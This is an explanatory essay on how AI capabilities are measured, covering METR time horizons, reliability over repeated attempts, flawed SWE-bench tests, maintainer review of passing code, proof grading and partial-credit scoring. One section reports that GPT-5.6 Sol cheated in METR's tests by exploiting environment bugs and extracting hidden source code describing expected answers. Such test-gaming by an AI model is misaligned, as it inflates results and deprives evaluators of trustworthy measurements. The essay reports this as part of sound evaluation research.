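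Patel and colleagues also used checkpoints from early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its final accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 points with their measure, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. Their measure was the most accurate on five benchmarks, and they describe it as comparable on the others. On OpenBookQA, a science test, however, it missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact.

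In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the formula with a neural network, NeuNeu, trained on 144 earlier training runs to predict how accuracy develops. After seeing the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicted accuracy for the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 points across 66 tasks. An S-shaped formula based on loss had an average error of 3.6 points, even though it was given the true loss at every later stage. When comparing two training set-ups, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would perform better in the end 76.6% of the time.

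Whether an error of two points is large depends on how much the score changes. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, guessing the average accuracy of earlier runs is off by 3.9 points, and NeuNeu is off by 2.0. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the same guess is off by 6.6 points and NeuNeu by 0.5. NeuNeu also gives a range for each prediction. Its 80% ranges contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time, so they are only slightly too narrow.

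NeuNeu makes its first forecast after a fifth of the training is done, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but can't predict the finished model's abilities before the run starts.

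## How reliable success must be on long tasks

By 2025, researchers were testing agents on tasks that take skilled people hours. A finished result on such a task clearly has value, but an agent may produce one in only some of its attempts. The debate therefore shifted from what a nearly correct answer is worth, the subject of the 2023 dispute, to how often an agent has to succeed.

Time horizon is the best-known measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

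### From verdicts to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170, ranging from one-second questions to software projects of up to 30 hours.
2. Time skilled people on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or an estimate if there are none.
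3. Run each agent about eight times on each task and score every run 1 or 0. If a task has a graded score, convert it to pass or fail at a human level. For seven research tasks in machine learning, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in about eight hours.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length, and find the length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve is

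success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls with length. If h is one hour and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Each run scores 0 or 1, but h can take any positive value, so all-or-nothing scoring can still produce a continuous measure of progress. h rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. This works because the suite includes tasks short enough for the weakest model to complete and tasks long enough to challenge the strongest. In the 2022 arithmetic tests, by contrast, all questions of one type were about equally hard, and the small models scored close to zero on all of them.

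METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people and ignores how long the agent takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work for two hours. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later suite of 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

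### Horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

How much progress a new model appears to show can depend heavily on the success rate chosen. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, so someone who needs an 80% success rate would have seen little progress.

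The gap is much wider than a simple theory predicted. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate if the task were a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, as in the mirage paper's formula for tokens, and the agent could not recover from a failed one. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

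If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to the first ratio, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09. Its 80% horizon is 27 minutes, but with a constant failure rate it would succeed on 94% of tasks of that length.

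In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, persuaded by an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull, whose parameter k shows whether the failure rate rises (k above 1), stays constant (k = 1) or falls (k below 1) as a task goes on. k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Agents would then do worse on short tasks than a constant rate implies, and better on very long ones. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5's wide gap to show up as an unusually low k. It didn't, which he found puzzling, though he noted that the data for any one model are noisy.

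*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another alternative, which treats a task like a chess opponent. In its simplest form, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is the model's 50% horizon and t is the task's duration. This is METR's curve with β = 1. All the curves below have Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, and the last also passes through its measured 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
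|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| h/(h + t) | 72 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's curve through both measured horizons | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

The 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost 40. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull, yet the two can give 99% horizons that differ 20-fold, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". Even the 80% horizon of 27 minutes is less certain than it looks, because it lies in a range where difficulty hardly depends on task length. If an agent succeeds on about 80% of tasks throughout that range, different verdicts on a few tasks could change its 80% horizon several-fold.

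The failure rate may also only appear to fall with task length because the average mixes easier and harder tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that gives 72% at one hour would give 7% at eight. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall with length because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

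In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that no horizon curve of METR's form can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that the rate doesn't steadily fall for the five strongest models on the original suite, but on the later suite the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, so it is still unclear how failure rates change during a task.

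### One success in eight attempts, or eight in eight

As with the HumanEval averages, a 50% success rate doesn't show whether an agent solves every task half the time or always solves the same half of the tasks. In the second case, retrying a failed task doesn't help, but a user who has learned which tasks the agent can do may be able to rely on it completely for those.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) is 1 − (1 − s)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is s^k. With eight attempts, the two are far apart:

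| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 8 succeeds | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 17% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 66% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

A mathematician with a proof checker can discard failed attempts and needs only one success. The same is true of some attackers. A company that lets an agent run its payroll unattended needs every run to be right. If the agent has a 95% chance of getting each monthly run right, the company has a 54% chance of a year without a mistake.

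*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. Each model attempted each task eight times, and an attempt passed only if it met all the criteria for its task, about 14 on average. Muse Spark 1.1 solved the highest share of tasks at least once, 21.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the highest share all eight times, 2.6%, or about four tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average share of criteria met, 56.4%.

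So the best model depends on the measure, although the margins at the top are small. The difference between the measures is more important. Muse Spark 1.1 can't have solved more than 2.6% of the tasks every time, so at least seven in eight of the tasks it solved at all were ones it also failed. An accountant who checks every result might still find it useful, but one who doesn't could not rely on it. (Some failures may be the grader's. It rejected 2.6% of the criteria that human experts considered met, and if such errors were independent, perfect answers to a ten-criterion task would pass all eight times only about 13% of the time.)

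Benchek and colleagues rank the models by the share of criteria met, because it separates models that do most of a task from models that fail outright. They treat success in at least one of eight attempts as a ceiling on what current agents can do, and success in all eight as a measure of the consistency that real use often requires.

On METR's software tasks, repeated runs by one model on the same task agree more often than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs. In an analysis that Ruiqi Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría estimated that the task length at which four runs out of four succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.

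Requiring an agent to succeed in four runs out of four shortens its time horizon by less than the 80% horizon suggests. If every task of a given length were equally hard for an agent, it would need an 84% chance of success on each run to have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four. The four-run horizon, the task length at which it has that 50% chance, would then be shorter than the 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The actual reduction is smaller because an agent that has solved a task once will probably solve it again. A low 80% horizon therefore reflects both unreliable agents and tasks they can't do at all, and more attempts help only with the unreliability.

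### Small gains per step and large gains in length

Long tasks also change what a graded score can reveal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to tokens and solve it for length. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't correct mistakes, the number of steps it completes with success rate s is

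H = ln s / ln p

An agent with 90% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. With 99% accuracy, it can complete 69 steps at the same success rate, and with 99.9%, 693. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point to step accuracy but makes the feasible task ten times longer. On a test of single steps, that improvement would look like almost no progress.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models needed no knowledge or planning of their own, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores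 were almost the same.

The whole-task score shows this difference between models but doesn't reveal its cause, because a run counts as a failure after one mistake, whatever happens next. The researchers therefore also scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, so the models were partly responding to their own errors.

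Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could execute 432. Step accuracy helped to find the cause of the failures, and the length of task the models could complete showed how much those failures mattered.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and disputed successes

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

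| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

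A graded score wouldn't have solved the problem, because a model that has found the hidden tests can raise the share it passes as easily as it can pass them all.

Even without this complication, the estimates for the strongest models were imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to establish an upper limit.

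### Whether 50% is too low a bar

In May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, and some commentators said that the model had broken the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success threshold, and that the same tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He argued that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a graph based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance".

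Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, finding that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for 50% horizons. If that continues, requiring a higher success rate delays when agents can handle tasks of a given length but doesn't change how fast that length grows. At that rate, a fivefold gap between the two horizons amounts to a delay of about 16 months. METR prefers the 50% horizon because it is easier to estimate. At 95%, the result depends on a few rare failures, some of which may be caused by faults in the tests.

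This is a good answer about the pace of progress up to 80%. It doesn't show how long a task users can hand over without checking, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure horizons at 95% with confidence. Marcus is right that the graph is of little use to people who need that level. Still, 50% success matters to users who can check and retry, and people don't always succeed either. By the same method, METR's paid human testers had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the pay encouraged people to give up early.

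Requiring a higher success rate also doesn't make the tasks more realistic. Witkin warns in *Against the METR graph* against reading too much into even the 80% figures, partly because few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares those figures with ones that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. He estimates that AI can do real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for faulty tasks and tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's graph are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

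Part of that gap comes from whose work is timed. On a few issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's horizons are mostly based on the times of people new to the work, while a company's researchers know their own code. This difference in familiarity could explain much of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

### Tasks without an obvious pass mark

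METR published an assessment in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and finds models weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. That result is clear for anyone who wanted a usable evaluation, but a success rate of zero can't show whether the next model's designs are any closer to being useful.

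METR has proposed a measure for some open-ended work that needs no pass mark, called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but calls this figure very uncertain.

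Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, a speedup of about 1.5%. A small speedup is useful to anyone who trains the model, so partial progress in this contest is valuable even if it doesn't predict later success.

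## When passing the test is not the same as doing the work

Wei's argument for all-or-nothing scores assumes that success on the benchmark is what people want. But users rarely judge the results themselves, because that would take too long. Usually a program compares each result with an answer key or runs tests on it. The verdict is therefore a surrogate measure too, since the program can reject work that a user would accept or accept work that a user would reject.

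### Errors in the tests of SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the problem. It succeeds only if its change passes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after the fix, while the other checks that everything else still works.

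OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited problems.

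The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of programs ignores some of the information in the code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

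The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If the other 418 are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that only 5% to 10% of the set is flawed, partly because the set includes only issues whose fixes the projects had accepted. Each problem therefore has a correct solution, but its tests may still reject other correct solutions.

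Models sometimes pass the flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, information that probably came from its training data. Passing a problem like this may be a sign of memory, and a model that fails may still have written a good fix.

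OpenAI's audit was a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because it picked problems that a model often failed. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) checked for lenient tests by using results from stricter tests, written by another team, for the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing changes. At that rate, an agent with an official score of 78% would drop to about 64%, assuming the stricter tests are right. Some of them may also reject correct code.

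Neighbouring agents on this leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart, far less than the correction. Using the stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't tied. But removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise. The stricter tests were more useful for larger differences, reducing the number of agents statistically indistinguishable from the leader from 23 to 5.

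Lenient tests distort results most when success is rare. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the tests also accept 2% of its incorrect attempts. About 3% of attempts pass, and two thirds of those are wrong. Someone who lets the model retry until the tests pass will usually get a wrong program, and a researcher who samples thousands of attempts to measure the success rate will overestimate it threefold.

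### Code that passes and code that a project would accept

Code can pass its tests and still need more work before a project can use it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that none could be merged, meaning added to the project's code, without substantial extra work.

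Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests, so the sample is very small. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch. On these rough estimates, even a failed attempt saved some work, and a passing one saved about 22 minutes more.

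A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of these.

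METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to correct for the maintainers' strictness, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. On average, the corrected rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores.

Maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had already accepted, so their decisions are a noisy standard, and a model could do excellent work and still fail often. For this reason, METR had also asked them to score how far each change had got towards being mergeable. The human changes averaged 90%, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more, which suggests that many of the rejected ones were close. When METR counted every change above 80% as a pass, the models' corrected rates were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers'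 strictness about final details can't explain the gap.

Some of the rejected changes were faulted only for poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while people normally revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since.

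METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, across 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's judged particular changes, which may have failed an unfair test and had other faults too. METR also covered only three of the 12 projects and didn't select for problems that are hard for models.

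Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has tried to build the maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. More than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require of each change, spending over 40 hours per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest tasks, at 13.4%, according to the software company Hyrax (2026). Hyrax takes this to mean that maintainers would reject the other 86.6%. This slightly overstates the result, because the benchmark applies written criteria instead of asking a maintainer about each change, and METR's maintainers didn't accept all the human work either.

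### Right answers without proofs

In mathematics, the final answer often stands in for the argument behind it. The answer is easy to check, but a model can reach it by guessing from a pattern. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, and someone might guess that it always does. That guess fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. But many other patterns do continue, and guessing from one of them earns full marks on a test that checks only the answer.

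*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested language models on the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with expert graders marking their proofs. The models had instructions to include every step, not just the result. The best model got 25% of the points and all the others got less than 5%, even though such models were doing well in competitions that check only final answers.

The 25% is a graded score, because olympiad graders give each proof 0 to 7 points. So here the all-or-nothing score made the models look far better than the graded one did. What the grader examines can matter more than whether the score allows partial credit.

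The points also reflect how hard each step is. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing language models on mathematics, includes instructions for a model that writes marking schemes from official solutions. The model must assess each step's difficulty before assigning it points. It must also list common arguments that earn nothing, such as a conjecture without a proof. A long and mostly valid proof can therefore get a low mark if it skips the one difficult step.

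Proof grading still depends mainly on experts, which makes it expensive. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared automated graders' marks with experts' marks on solutions to the 2025 olympiad. The paper's own grader improved on the best earlier one by 26.4% on a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements most, and had 14% less grading error. Most of the earlier grader's error remains, so an automated mark is still an imperfect substitute for an expert's.

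The models have improved as well. In June 2026, Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of mathematical problems the models hadn't seen before. Top mathematicians still did better. The problems and the marking differ from the olympiad's, so the score isn't directly comparable with the 25%, but the very low marks of early 2025 no longer describe the best models.

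### What a pass leaves out

A correct verdict can also leave out useful information. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, asks an agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but reports only whether it finished within a limit, although the times would show which agent did better.

Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a limit in this way. They ran four models on 13 of them, three times each, and kept the measurements. Three of the models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were statistically tied on pass/fail. On the portfolio-optimization task, all their attempts passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. Someone who runs such a program once a month would hardly notice the difference, but a company that runs it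 all day would save a lot of computing time.

To see how much this matters for comparing models, Dong and colleagues also rescored published results from several benchmarks. They sorted the best models on each benchmark into groups whose members were too close to separate statistically, so more groups mean a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | Official score | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the pass mark | Credit above it too |
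|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

ALE-Bench is the clearest case for graded scores. Its official contest score separates the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues instead gave a model a pass for doing at least as well as the median human contestant, all ten fell into one group. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Partial credit below the pass mark couldn't separate the best models, because they nearly always scored above it.

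Raising the pass mark helped distinguish only the newest models from one another. When a model had to match the winner of each contest to pass, the later top ten split into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem. A single pass mark can distinguish only between models whose ability is close to it.

The other benchmarks give less support to graded scores. On MLE-bench, models pass by earning a medal in a data-science contest. This pass-or-fail scoring separated the top ten models into four groups, while graded scoring separated them into only three, because the contests' measures include extreme values that add noise.

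SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, but it couldn't separate any of the seven models. A simple pass mark set at the expert's speed-up separated them into four groups, though it covers 430 tasks and the official score covers all 498. The official score is a harmonic mean, which gives the worst results a lot of weight. Suppose one model makes three programs ten times faster and slows a fourth to a tenth of its speed. Its harmonic mean is 0.39. A model that only doubles the speed of the first three and slows the fourth just as much gets 0.35. The scores are close because both models slowed the fourth program so much, even though the first model did much better on the other three.

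More groups also don't prove that a score measures the right thing. Across all the later models on ALE-Bench, Dong and colleagues' preferred graded score agreed with the human contest rating only slightly better than the pass mark did, and the difference could be due to chance.

Their preferred score keeps an all-or-nothing check and adds a graded measure of quality:

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J₀) / log(J₁/J₀)))

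G is 1 if the result passes the check and 0 otherwise, so a program that gives wrong results scores 0 however fast it is. J is the measured quantity (such as speed), J₀ is a baseline, and J₁ is the level that an expert reached. If the expert made a program four times as fast as the baseline, a model that doubles the speed gets 0.5, one that matches the expert gets 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast gets 2. The score is capped at 3 so that one very high result doesn't dominate the average.

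This works only for tasks whose tests measure a quantity. Dong and colleagues sampled 80 tasks from three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and found none whose tests did. Partial credit for those tasks has to come from a list of requirements.

### How 90% can mean nearly done or useless

Suppose an agent fills in a form to pay a supplier, and a grader checks ten things: the supplier's name, invoice number, invoice date, due date, amount, currency, tax, account code, bank account number and a short description. An agent that gets only the description wrong scores 90%, and a clerk can fix the mistake in seconds. An agent that gets only the bank account number wrong also scores 90%, but the money goes to a stranger. A blank form scores 0% but does less harm than the one with the wrong account number, because nobody can make a payment from it.

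The average score across many forms also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. If ten forms have ten fields each, the average is 90% whether every form has one mistake or nine forms are perfect and one is blank. The success rate is 0% in the first case and 90% in the second.

APEX-Accounting, the bookkeeping benchmark from the previous section, ranks models by a score of this kind. Benchek and colleagues weight every criterion equally and limit each to one fact or judgement, so that a model doesn't lose credit for correct facts because of one mistake. This helps the score reflect how much of the work is right. But the people who built the tasks also planted contradictions in the companies' records, and a model that misses one might fail only one criterion out of about 14, even if the mistake makes the accounts unusable.

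Giving important criteria more weight would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the bank account number counted for half the marks on the payment form, the dangerous form would still score 50%, which is more than the blank form.

### Checklists with a flag for violations

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, evaluate each attempt against a checklist. A language model writes the checklist for each task from the instructions and the official test. Another judges each item from the log of what the agent did, or abstains if the log doesn't contain enough evidence. The paper reports three numbers for each attempt. The first is the share of checklist items that the agent met. The second is a flag that is 1 if the agent violated no item and 0 otherwise, so that readers can see a single fatal mistake even when the share is high. The third,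 called evidence coverage, is the share of items that got a verdict. Items without a verdict don't affect the other two numbers.

In the paper's main example, three attempts at the same spreadsheet task met three, five and nine of the nine checklist items, but all failed the official test. The attempt that met all nine shows a weakness of the flag, which was 1 because the log contained no violation, even though the official test rejected the file the agent saved.

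Over 4,455 attempts, the flag agreed with the official result only 66.4% of the time. People who read the logs had similar trouble, rating the progress of successful attempts at 8.86 out of 10 on average and that of failed ones at 7.88.

The checklist is therefore a poor replacement for the official test, but it can help explain the result. Qin and colleagues compared attempts with and without a "skill", a set of written instructions for the agent. In 879 pairs, both attempts failed, so the success rate showed no effect. With the skill, the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Some skills seem to have helped and others hurt, without changing whether the agent completed the task.

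Even this depends on what the log contains. On SWE-bench Verified, Qin and colleagues compared a successful attempt with a failed one at each problem. In 58 of the 74 pairs with enough evidence to compare, both attempts got the same checklist score.

### Requiring every core task to pass

Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyFrontBench*, decide in advance which requirements an agent can't make up for elsewhere. The benchmark has 100 problems in which an agent builds an interactive web page or application. Each problem consists of several tasks, and each task has its own criteria. The rules for success are:

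1. Some criteria are mandatory, because the user can't reach the main goal without them. A task with mandatory criteria is a core task.
2. A core task passes only if the agent meets all its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall.
3. The application succeeds only if it runs and every core task passes in the same version.

Five models averaged a task score of 87.7% but succeeded on only 51.5% of applications. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest task score, 90.5%, but ranked third on success, within two points of first place. In a separate set of 30 problems, almost a third of failed attempts had a task score of at least 90%.

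One of these was a financial dashboard that scored 90.48%. If a user entered a negative transfer amount, the application silently made it positive and went on to the confirmation page. After a valid transfer, the budget page didn't change. Most people would agree that nobody should use it to manage money, whatever its average score.

Another failure is more debatable. An animation of an octopus playing the drums met all its mandatory criteria and had a task score of 87.5%. It failed because two core tasks scored below the 80% minimum, partly for arms that didn't taper naturally and drums that didn't respond in time with the sticks. Someone who wanted a quick illustration might have been happy with it.

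The result depends a good deal on that limit. In the separate set, the average success rate was 58% with a limit of 75%, 51% with 80% and 45% with 90%. Qiao and colleagues chose 80% before they ran the main test, so they couldn't pick the limit that gave the most striking result, but this doesn't show that users would choose the same limit. The language model that judged the criteria also agreed with human reviewers only 83% of the time. Such errors partly cancel out in an average, but a single one can change the verdict on a whole application. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked those verdicts directly against people's.

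Together, the two scores show how much of the work failed attempts complete on average. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the computer tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Completed tasks have a partial score of 100%, so the others must average about 43%. In JoyFrontBench's main test, the failed applications must average at least 75%, even if every successful one had a perfect task score. A failed attempt there usually leaves someone with a mostly finished application to repair, while failures on OSWorld 2.0 leave more than half of the checked work undone on average. The models and tasks differ, so this doesn't show that building web pages is easier than using a computer.

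## Completed tasks and partial progress in tests of dangerous capabilities

One argument holds that dangerous capabilities are the clearest case for all-or-nothing scores, because great harm requires a finished result. If a model helps a person through nine of the ten stages of an attack but the person fails at the tenth, there may be no victims. A mostly finished web application, by contrast, is still useful to someone who can repair it.

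The argument works best for a weapon that either functions or doesn't, and is weaker for a computer intrusion, since someone who fails to take over a network may still steal files.

### Partial ability as a warning and as a danger

One early reader of the mirage paper accepted the argument, writing that people might be fine with an AI that could design up to 90% of a pathogen, but not with one that could design all of it. The reader still found the paper encouraging because researchers could look for graded scores that rise before an AI can produce the finished result. Wei asked for surrogate measures of this kind.

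Scores that measure partial progress toward a dangerous capability may be hard to find. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: An Explainer*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model, spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time didn't seem to help. According to the explainer, it would not be straightforward to develop a graded score that could predict the scale at which a later model would help.

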